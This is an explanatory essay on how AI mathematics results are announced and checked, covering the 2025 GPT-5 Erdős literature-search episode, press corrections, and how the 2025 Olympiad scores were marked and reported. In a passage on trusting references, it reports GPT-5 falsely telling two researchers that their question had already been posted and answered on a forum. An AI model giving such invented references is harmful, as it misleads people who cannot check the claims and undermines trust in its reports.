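# Hype and reporting in AI mathematics announcements: what companies and the press said, and what researchers said

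## What does it mean to say that an AI has solved a mathematics problem?

AI companies use mathematics to show what their models can do. Since 2025 their announcements have moved from school contest problems to open research questions, and in 2026 to a few of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have often described the same results differently. Sometimes the answer was already in print, as with the ten problems that OpenAI credited to its model GPT-5 in October 2025. Sometimes the problem was easy, but nobody had got round to solving it. In some cases, the doubters' predictions were wrong.

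Much of the disagreement comes from the word "solved", which can mean several different things. Separating them requires some background on what a proof is and how mathematicians come to believe one.

### Proofs and open problems

A proof is an argument that gets from accepted starting points to a new statement by steps that leave no room for exceptions. For example, we can prove that there are runs of consecutive whole numbers of every length that contain no primes. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The numbers from 24 to 28 make a run of five, but even a million such examples would not cover every length. To prove the general statement, we can start with the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6, which is 720. Then 722 is a multiple of 2, 723 of 3, 724 of 4, 725 of 5 and 726 of 6, so none of those five numbers is prime. The same method works for any length.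 For a run of a thousand, we multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,001 and start the run at that product plus 2.

Research proofs work the same way, but they can run to hundreds of pages and skip steps that a specialist could fill in. Readers have to judge whether those steps are routine. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, concludes that mathematicians accept proofs by community standards, so an accepted proof may turn out to be wrong. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought these standards much more reliable than formal documents, but he wrote before computers could check research proofs on any scale.

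In formal verification, someone writes both the statement and the proof as computer code, and a program checks every inference down to the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

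Formal proofs used to be very laborious to write. Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how proofs win acceptance, a panel of journal referees spent years on it and reportedly ended up "99% certain". The formal version then took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in eleven days. AI results are therefore now often described as "checked in Lean". That check covers the statement as someone typed it, which may differ from the one a mathematician had in mind.

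An open problem is a question with no known published answer. The mathematical literature is enormous and has no complete index, so "open" on a problem list often means only that the person who keeps the list doesn't know of an answer.

The most important list for AI is the Erdős problems website. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them online in 2023. On 17 October 2026 the site held 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*. They range from minor curiosities to central questions of number theory, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

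According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that Google DeepMind led, an "open" label on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional has searched the internet for a solution and found none. One "open" problem in the study had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled an Erdős question.

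### How mathematicians come to accept a result

A mathematician who believes she has a proof usually shows it to a few colleagues and then posts a preprint, a public draft that no journal has yet examined. She presents it in seminars, where specialists question it, and submits it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more experts, called referees, to read it. Full acceptance comes later, when other people rebuild the argument in their own terms and start using it. According to *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), a very sophisticated advance needs experts who appreciate the overall strategy and a specialist in each technique to verify the part that relies on it.

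Refereeing does less to establish that a proof is correct than outsiders tend to suppose. Editors of leading journals have told interviewers that they judge importance first, and that the slower check of correctness doesn't guarantee that a paper is right, as Fukui reports. Refereeing can catch serious errors, as it did after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. A referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired about a year later. But mathematicians sometimes accept a proof that was never submitted to a journal. Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and the community accepted it after other mathematicians wrote long accounts that checked it and filled it in. Publication also doesn't ensure acceptance. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers,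 appeared in a journal in 2021, after two prominent mathematicians had reported a gap in it, and most of the field still doesn't accept it.

The closest thing to an official definition of "solved" is in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*. Before the institute will consider paying for a solution to one of its seven prize problems, the solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it.

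### How companies announce one

With AI results, the announcement usually comes first, as an employee's post on X or a company blog post. A paper may appear at the same time, later, or not at all. Outsiders then do much of the checking in public, often without advance notice of the result.

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for some of the world's best high-school students. The announcements of these results were the first to make many mathematicians pay attention, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes the results as the tipping point. But Olympiad problems are puzzles whose setters already know the answers, so a high score is evidence of skill at hard puzzles and only indirect evidence of the ability to do research.

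The research announcements of 2026 took very different forms. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This announcement had something fairly close to advance refereeing, because OpenAI's blog post came with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof and its importance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports.

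In October the same company put 722 articles online at once, with "OpenAI" as the only author and an average of three hours of model time per result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Most of them had not been through anything like refereeing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), put the share with some Lean code at around 45%. A sign error has since invalidated three of the articles without any.

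On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about how the primes are distributed. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no human-readable proof. Dozens of people rebuilt the code on their own machines, and within a day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) carried a statement certifying the result as correct.

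Whether the problem was solved at that point depends on what counts as a solution. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Fukui holds that once mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement, the computer's check does the part of a referee's job that concerns correctness. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), written three months before the Riemann proof, argues that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if it has been formally verified. Fukui agrees that someone still has to supply the missing explanation, so the two differ over what to call the result until then. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November in the ordinary sense of "true", but under the Clay institute's rules it could not count as settled for at least two years.

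The unit distance result came from an internal model that the company has not released. Outsiders can check the proof, but they cannot run the model on this problem or others to find out how often it succeeds.

### Six claims in one sentence

Go back to the runs without primes, and imagine that the question sits on a list of open problems and that a company announces its model has solved it. The announcement invites the public to believe six things, any of which could be false:

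1. The proof is correct. If the model had started its run at the product plus 1, the argument would fail, because 1 × 2 × 3 + 1 is 7, a prime.
2. The proof answers the question that was meant. If the typed version had lost the word "consecutive", the numbers 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on would give a valid proof of something worthless.
3. The answer is new. The argument with the product is a textbook one, so a model that produced it would have either looked it up or rediscovered it.
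4. The model did the work. If the person at the keyboard had suggested multiplying the numbers together, the model would have supplied only the last few lines.
5. The problem was hard or important. A good student could settle this one in an afternoon, and it would have stayed on the list only because nobody tried.
6. The success was not one of many unreported attempts. The company might have fed its model 200 questions and announced the single one it got right.

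Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. A literature search can find an earlier proof but cannot show that none exists, so a claim to be first gets stronger only as more people look and find nothing.

It can be hard to say whether a person or a model solved a problem when both contributed. Researchers tend to call a result autonomous when people supplied the problem but no mathematical ideas. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a set of unsolved problems for testing models, used to credit AI only for autonomous results and credited humans with everything else. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains that the group added the label "human + AI" in September 2026 because people had solved several problems by steering a model through many rounds, and would probably have failed without it.

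Calling something "an Erdős problem" gives little indication of its importance. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "without any hesitation". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on the site to test AI models, selecting them for interest and difficulty. A model could solve a fair number of the other 584 without doing anything a specialist would find remarkable.

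Referees have long checked most of this. Fukui lists their jobs as assessing correctness, whether the paper proves what its introduction promises, significance (including newness), clarity to other mathematicians and, indirectly, credit. Referees don't ask how many other problems the author failed to solve, because those failures don't affect whether the theorem is true. The number matters when a company offers the theorem as evidence about its model. If the model attempted 200 problems and solved only this one, its success rate is 0.5%, compared with 100% if it attempted no others.

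Companies seldom give that second number. Tao writes that much of the public evidence on AI and mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias, the distortion that arises when people publish successes but not failures. The amount of human help and the computing cost often go unstated too, and outsiders can't reconstruct any of this information when the model is internal.

### Hype, in both directions

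Hype, in a neutral sense, is a public claim stronger than the evidence its maker had or showed, whatever the motive and whether or not the claim is true. A company that announces a solution before anyone has checked the proof has overstated its evidence, even if the proof later holds up. Readers can therefore judge whether an announcement is hype on the day it appears, from what the company showed.

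Dismissals can also go beyond the evidence. Someone who insists that the model copied its argument about primes from a textbook, but can't produce the textbook, has claimed more than they have shown. Low estimates of the models can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine quoted Terence Tao comparing AI systems to little jumping robots, "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". He was talking about the systems of that spring, and may well have been right about them, but a reader who took the remark as a forecast would have been surprised by the unit distance result in May and much more surprised in November.

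## What happened when OpenAI said GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems?

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website still listed as open. The people who ran the search presented it as a literature search, but within a week Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. He deleted the post after Bloom objected. Some of the news coverage that followed also contained mistakes.

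### From a joke to a claim

The search began with Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University. While browsing Bloom's site one evening that month, he noticed problem 339, which seemed to him too easy to be open. He told Scientific American that he used to search Google for such problems and would eventually find a reference. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT. According to its response, a solution had already been published.

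Problem 339 is about writing numbers as sums. For example, every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham considered any set of whole numbers where, similarly, every positive whole number is a sum of at most *r* members of the set, perhaps with a few small exceptions. They asked whether the sums of exactly *r* different members always make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers.

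The question comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations, so anyone looking for the answer would have had a lot to search through. Visitors to Bloom's site had already discussed the question. GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that spends longer on each question, found the solution on the first query, from a screenshot of the problem's page, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI researchers and outside scientists published that paper on 20 November. Sawhney wrote its section on the Erdős search with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his university to work at OpenAI.

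Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, announced the find on X. He wrote that the model was "superhuman at literature search" and had just solved problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) puts the first "solved" in quotation marks, which suggests that Bubeck was joking. He left the marks out when he quoted himself later that month, so eWeek may have added them. Either way, the rest of the sentence made clear that the result was not new.

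Sawhney had by then joined Sellke, and the two ran the rest of the open list through the model. Sellke posted that they had put thousands of queries to GPT-5 and had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". He gave each problem's number and added eleven more on which the model had found partial progress.

Bubeck and Weil then passed the news on to a much larger audience. About 100,000 people saw Bubeck's post, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*. Weil's is the one that most of the press quoted. It differs from Sellke's in four places:

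| | Sellke | Weil |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the solutions | "we", using "thousands of GPT5 queries" | "GPT-5" |
| Status of the ten problems | "listed as open" | "previously unsolved" |
| How long they had been open | not stated | "open for decades" |
| The other eleven | "significant partial progress that we added to the official website" | "made progress on 11 others" |

Most of the misunderstanding came from Weil shortening his colleague Sellke's message. He kept the count and Sellke's phrase "found solutions" but dropped the words "listed as open". In mathematics, finding a solution normally means working it out, and only the dropped words had kept Sellke's message from being misleading. Without them, Weil's sentence could hardly be read as anything except a claim of new proofs.

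Weil added the phrase "open for decades", and it was wrong for at least one of the ten problems. Problem 1043 comes from a 1958 paper, and Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961.

Accounts date Weil's post to either 17 or 18 October, and the 17th is more likely in American time. Marcus dates Bubeck's large claim to Friday, the 17th, and says Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded within hours. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* puts Hassabis's reply before Weil deleted his post, so the post was already up when Hassabis wrote. X shows post times in the reader's own time zone, and Friday evening in California is Saturday morning in Britain, where Bloom and Hassabis work. The time difference would also explain why eWeek dates Bubeck's joke to 12 October when Bubeck calls it his "October 11 tweet".

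### The correction and the replies

Bloom, who owns the website, replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that the model had only turned up existing papers that solved the problems and that he hadn't known about. He added that an "open" label on the site meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he started the list for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were solved and which were forgotten. By December 2025, the pages of open problems carried his disclaimer advising readers to search the literature before doing any serious work. As a graduate student, Sawhney had worked on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question before he found a 1976 solution with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

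The most widely shared remarks came from OpenAI's competitors. Hassabis wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist by his own petard", meaning blown up by his own bomb. Neither remark included any information about the problems. Bloom, who had no rival product to sell, had already settled the matter in his reply.

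Weil deleted his post and acknowledged the error, saying he had misunderstood Sellke's post. This is believable, because Sellke's wording was easy to misread. But Sellke worked at the same company, and asking him before posting would have cleared it up.

Bubeck deleted his post on the Saturday. His defence, by contrast, was that people had misunderstood *him*. Marcus wrote that he knew nobody who believed this. A few days later Bubeck published a longer explanation, conceding that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion". He wrote that his point had never been that AI was discovering results on its own. He called the post about problem 339 "tongue-in-cheek" and accepted that "this moment calls for a more serious tone".

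The post about 339 makes deliberate deception unlikely, since Bubeck had told his followers only six days earlier that the answer was old. But it also means that he could not claim ignorance, as Weil did. The Decoder, a German technology site, pointed out at the time that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose the words "found solutions". Most of the 100,000 people who saw his later post had presumably not seen the joke that explained it.

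Weil's post was clearly hype in the neutral sense, because he had a list of papers and announced them as discoveries. Sellke's post was true as written. Bubeck's was in between, because its accuracy depended on what the reader already knew.

The company's next account, a November paper co-written by Weil, was much more careful. It describes the ten results as "previously published solutions". It also lists ten cases of partial progress instead of eleven, because the website had misprinted the statement of the eleventh, problem 1041. One of the ten "solved" problems was only the second of two parts of problem 883. Few people seem to have noticed these revisions. In February 2026 Scientific American was still reporting partial solutions to eleven problems.

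Weil's deleted post came up again in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, this time a new result. TechCrunch reminded its readers of the post near the top of its report, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reproduced.

### Corrections that overshot

The press caught the main error within about two days. The corrections had problems too, and they deserve the same scrutiny as the posts.

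The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the claim "a dramatic *misinterpretation*", but eWeek, Sherwood News and the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) all have "misrepresentation". Misrepresenting something means giving other people a false picture of it, while misinterpreting it means reading it wrongly, which is what Weil said he had done. The misquotation made Bloom sound as if he were accepting Weil's excuse.

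A larger error appeared in Bloomberg. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) rightly called Weil's post misleading, but it also said that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". GPT-5 did get its answers from the internet, but it did not present them as its own. It gave Sawhney a reference to somebody else's paper, and the value of the exercise lay in those references. Weil, an OpenAI executive, presented the solutions as new. Olson's sentence blames the model for his mistake and makes a careless summary sound like plagiarism. Bloomberg marked the column as corrected but kept the sentence, and The Japan Times (2025) reprinted it on 28 October.

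Others were dismissive but not wrong on the facts. Marcus wrote that the model had crawled the web for existing solutions to the problems, though he admitted he was "oversimplifying slightly". A friend of his compared the claim to telling your girlfriend that you have "figured out" something you just googled. The joke is fair to Weil's post, and readers can check how well it describes what GPT-5 did, because Sawhney and Sellke published several of the cases in detail.

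### What the search was worth

For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the page or a screenshot of it and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, regardless of the label. They ran many queries in parallel through OpenAI's API and internal tools, then used GPT-5 again to filter the answers. They thought anyone could have got similar results for a given problem with ordinary ChatGPT. Most of OpenAI's later announcements, by contrast, relied on internal models.

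Three of the cases show what the model was doing that a keyword search would not.

Problem 515, from 1961, concerns entire functions, which are defined and smooth at every complex number. It asks whether, for every entire function *f* that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|*f*|^λ is finite for every positive λ. Three mathematicians proved a more general result in 1984, in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. They studied integrals of e^(−*F*), where *F* is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never above its average around the circle. The function λ log |*f*| is subharmonic, and taking it as *F* makes e^(−*F*) equal to 1/|*f*|^λ, so their theorem covers Erdős's question. Someone who searched for the integral as Erdős wrote it would probably not have found the paper.

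The logarithm of |*f*| is minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, so the theorem applies only if the 1984 definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to confirm that it does, and GPT-5 helped by pointing them to the relevant passages.

With problem 750 the model had to supply a step of its own. The problem is to find a network that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour, but in which every group of *m* points contains nearly half, meaning at least (½ − ε)*m* for some small number ε, with no links among themselves. A 1982 paper proves a differently worded result, that in such a network every group of *m* points can be made to contain (1 − ε)*m* that split into two sides, with no links inside either side. GPT-5 found the paper and observed that the larger side must have at least (1 − ε)*m*/2 points, which is more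 than enough. It made this easy deduction without being asked, though the result settles only part of the problem.

Problem 1043 asks whether the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1 always casts a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by giving an example whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. His solution was hard to find because it was in a remark between two theorems, and the published review of his paper did not mention it. The main work was in an earlier paper of his, in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument.

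Bubeck and colleagues conclude from such cases that the model applied "a genuine understanding of mathematics". The result is valuable even without such a strong claim, which comes from a paper written largely by the model's makers. The cases do show that GPT-5 could match problems to theorems by their content even when they shared no vocabulary, so "Googled" understates what it did. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call these models "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

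At the end of October the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The ten solutions covered about 1.5% of those, so most of Bloom's "open" labels stood. This was a modest yield given that each solution took hundreds of queries, but the usual pace was also slow. According to Quanta Magazine, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month, counting both new proofs and rediscovered ones. At that rate, the ten solutions that two people found with a chatbot in about a week would have taken nearly two months.

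The evidence on how far to trust GPT-5's references is mixed. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. But in the same paper, two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, describe asking GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes. It told them that one of them had already posted the question on a web forum and received an answer there. Both claims were false. *The Social Proof* (2025), which draws on interviews with 30 mathematicians, lists literature search among the real uses of AI in research and invented citations among the main complaints.

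These findings may not conflict. Sawhney and Sellke used an automated filter, which could have removed bad references before they saw them, and they knew enough to judge each paper themselves. A false reference wastes a few minutes of an expert's time, but it does much more harm when the person asking cannot read the paper or passes the answer on without checking it.

Some of the later evidence comes from people with no stake in the October claim. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October, mostly by searching the literature. The figure comes from a public record that Terence Tao started. That is about 25 problems a month, more than four times the earlier rate, though some of the increase must be due to the many people the publicity brought to the site. In at least two cases a model had built an original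 proof with little human input. Sawhney and Sellke had themselves reported a new solution in November. It solved problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from three of the site's commenters.

The Decoder reported during the episode that Tao had long seen tedious work such as literature search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's own forum, reported that by March 2026 he was using AI to search the literature himself, and that he told a conference AI in mathematics and theoretical physics now "saves more time than it wastes".

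Bubeck's word "superhuman" is harder to support. Nobody gave a group of experts the same problems and the same number of hours, and ten finds do not show how many old solutions the model missed. After the October search, Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed searches on the site as a sign that a problem was probably still open. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate", and it is weak evidence, since GPT-5 certainly missed some old solutions. Problem 333 was on the open list when Sawhney and Sellke put every open problem to GPT-5, and it was still there at Christmas, when an undergraduate posted what he believed was the first solution, found with a newer model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it himself in a 1977 paper.

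## Who sets the test and marks it when a company reports a mathematics score?

The October posts caused trouble because readers could not tell whether the ten answers were new. Test scores avoid that problem because the people who set a test already know the answers. But a score can still mislead if the company paid for the test, saw the questions beforehand, picked its own markers, or let its model try each question many times and submitted the best attempt.

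Companies reported two much-discussed scores in the year before those posts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models). In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is the simpler case because no AI company helped set the questions.

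### How the Olympiad marks its contestants

Contestants work with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, nearly all of them for the proof, so a perfect score is 42. The medal boundaries depend on how the contestants do. In 2025 a gold medal took 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions, and 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

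Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, helped mark problem 3 in 2025 and describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), a blog post written under the name vEnhance. Before the exam, a team of markers called coordinators solves each problem and agrees on a scheme that fixes how many points each kind of partial progress earns. After the exam, each country's team leader argues for the country's students, while the coordinators try to hold everyone to the same standard. The scheme for problem 3 was so strict that Chen several times had to call over a senior colleague to confirm it to a team leader.

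### Four companies and their markers

OpenAI did not enter the competition. On 19 July one of its researchers, Alexander Wei, posted on X that an experimental model had taken the exam under the contestants' rules, without internet access or other tools, and had solved the first five problems. Three former Olympiad medallists hired by OpenAI marked each proof separately and settled on a score only when all three agreed. They gave the model 35 points without having the official marking schemes, which the Olympiad keeps confidential.

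Google DeepMind worked with the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Olympiad coordinators marked a Gemini model's answers by the criteria they used for students and gave it 35 points. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed the score in the same announcement.

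The start-up Harmonic and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had their models write proofs in Lean, so a program checked them. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, describes these entries in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Harmonic's model proved five of the six problems and ByteDance's proved four, which is silver-medal level. Neither model worked under the students' conditions, because someone had to rewrite the questions in a form the models could handle, and the models took days.

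| | Who or what checked the proofs | Problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | three former medallists hired by the company | 5 | the students' time limit |
| Google DeepMind | Olympiad coordinators | 5 | the students' time limit |
| Harmonic | Lean | 5 | days |
| ByteDance | Lean | 4 | days |

Thang Luong, who led Google's team, told the news site TechCrunch, in an interview reprinted by BusinessGhana (2025), that an evaluation not based on the Olympiad's own guidelines "could not make any claim about gold-medal level". This matters because OpenAI's model had scored exactly the minimum for gold. Marking schemes mostly decide what an incomplete solution is worth, and a complete proof should get seven points from any competent marker. But if a strict coordinator had taken off one point for a small gap in any of the five proofs, the model would have scored a silver.

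Kevin Buzzard complained that the companies had marked their own homework. That fairly describes OpenAI, which chose and paid its markers. It fits Google much less well, although one marker doubted how much official approval meant that year. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess their models' proofs on the spot. Such an assessment involves no marking scheme, no team leader, and no discussion with other coordinators to keep the marks consistent. The post names no company, so it doesn't show that Google's results were marked this way. Luong said that Google had been working with the organisers since the previous year.

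The better reply to Buzzard is that OpenAI and Google both published their proofs, so anyone with the training could read them, and some people did within days. One of them, commenting on the coordinator's post, went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get full marks, though OpenAI's answer to problem 4 "spends a lot of time talking its way around in circles". Epoch AI looked at all five problems and wrote in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that both models solved them "without a single logical gap".

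Readers can check part of OpenAI's proof themselves. Problem 3 concerns functions *f* that assign a positive whole number to every positive whole number, with the condition that *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all *a* and *b*. It asks how large *f*(*n*) can get compared with *n*, and the answer is at most 4*n*. Early in the solution, the problem splits into two cases. Either *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*, or *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*. The claim in the second case is that no odd prime can divide any value of *f*. If an odd prime *r* did divide *f*(*n*), then putting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r* into the condition would show that *f*(*n*), and therefore *r*, divides *r*^*n* − *f*(*r*)^*f*(*n*). This equals *r*^*n* − 1 because *f*(*r*) = 1. But *r* divides *r*^*n*, so it cannot also divide *r*^*n* − 1. Every value of *f* must therefore be a power of 2.

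The model wrote this in clipped notes ("So cannot. So indeed:"), but the step is sound, whoever marked it and whatever scheme they used.

### What the published proofs left out

A reader can't tell from a proof how many others the model discarded. Dolinar said that the Olympiad "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. When The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, asked about OpenAI's claim, the Australian Maths Trust, which hosted the event, referred it to that statement. An agency report carried by SpaceDaily quotes the Olympiad as saying that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models".

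Dolinar had also endorsed Google's score, but the two statements are compatible because the coordinators certified the answers, and nobody certified how the models had arrived at them. Google's announcement says this too, in its last sentence, after several paragraphs of acknowledgements.

Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, explained at the time why the method matters by imagining a team leader who bends the rules for six human contestants. The leader might give them days for each problem, let them work together, submit only the best of their six solutions, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if none was good enough. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold, and they would still have written every solution themselves. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported score whose method the company had not disclosed before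 the competition.

Google disclosed part of its method. Its model explored many possible solutions in parallel before answering, and its instructions included general tips on Olympiad problems. It also had access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. Wei said that OpenAI had used general-purpose methods and nothing specific to the Olympiad. In their announcements, neither company said how much computing its model used. Riehl objected that models often generate several solutions and pick the strongest, which students can't do. That is a good reason not to rank the models alongside the students. It matters much less for judging what the models can do, since a company can also run many copies of its model on real work.

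### The argument over timing

Wei posted OpenAI's result at about 6 p.m. on Saturday in eastern Australia, shortly after the closing ceremony. Google waited until Monday to announce its result, and its researchers publicly criticised OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected both sides' statements in a blog post.

Hassabis wrote that his company had respected "the IMO Board's original request" that all AI labs wait to announce their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their share of the attention. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, wrote that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he added. According to Brown, the Olympiad had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a version for Lean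 proofs. OpenAI declined because its model worked in ordinary language, and he said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version. The Olympiad did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment.

Both men may well be right about what they were told. An outside critic, Mikhail Samin, posted that the companies cooperating with the Olympiad had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed not to announce anything before the 28th. OpenAI was not cooperating, so it would not have been at that meeting. If Samin's account is correct, Google also announced a week early, which would explain why Hassabis wrote that Google had "now been given permission".

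OpenAI probably didn't break a promise, but it chose to stay outside the official process, so no Olympiad official had marked the gold-medal score it announced. Its claim that the proofs were correct was not hype by the definition used for Weil's post, because OpenAI showed the proofs. Calling the score "gold" went slightly beyond the evidence available that Saturday, though nobody has since found a gap in the proofs that would have lowered the score below gold.

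### The same model with 13 points and with 35

None of the four companies had tested a model that the public could use. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested such models. The group, at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out, before the problems can enter any training data.

For the Olympiad, the group gave the models considerable help. Each model wrote 32 proofs of each problem, then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. The group collected four such winners per problem from each model. Two people independently marked every answer without knowing which model had written it, using a marking scheme designed to resemble the official one.

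No public model reached the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 7.0 and xAI's Grok 4 with 5.0. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the competition, later scored 16.0. One of the markers looked at some of the proofs eliminated in the tournaments and estimated that, without this selection, the models would have earned less than 10% of the points.

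The experimental models had scored 35, and some of the difference must come from the computing used for each answer. Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor who got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems, with no additional training, by adding software that made the model check and repair its own drafts. According to the discussion under the coordinator's post, the published prompts also contained hints. For problem 1, the model was told to use induction, a standard technique that proves a statement for one number and then shows that it carries over to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore scored either 13 or 35 on this exam, depending on who ran it and how.

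Some of the scepticism about the public models was overstated. Riehl wrote in Scientific American that the five models in MathArena's first round "all failed to produce a single completely correct solution". But according to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro did solve problem 3, which Chen describes as the one problem that a public model solved consistently.

### How hard the five problems were

The difficulty of winning a gold medal varies with the problems. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that this exam could reveal very little about progress. It used Chen's difficulty ratings, which go from 5 for an easy Olympiad problem to 50 for one it calls "brutal".

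| Problem | Chen's rating | Epoch AI's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a single insight cracks it |
| 2 | 20 | a grind |
| 3 | 25 | surprisingly straightforward |
| 4 | 15 | straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | 15 | straightforward |
| 6 | 50 | needs creativity and abstraction |

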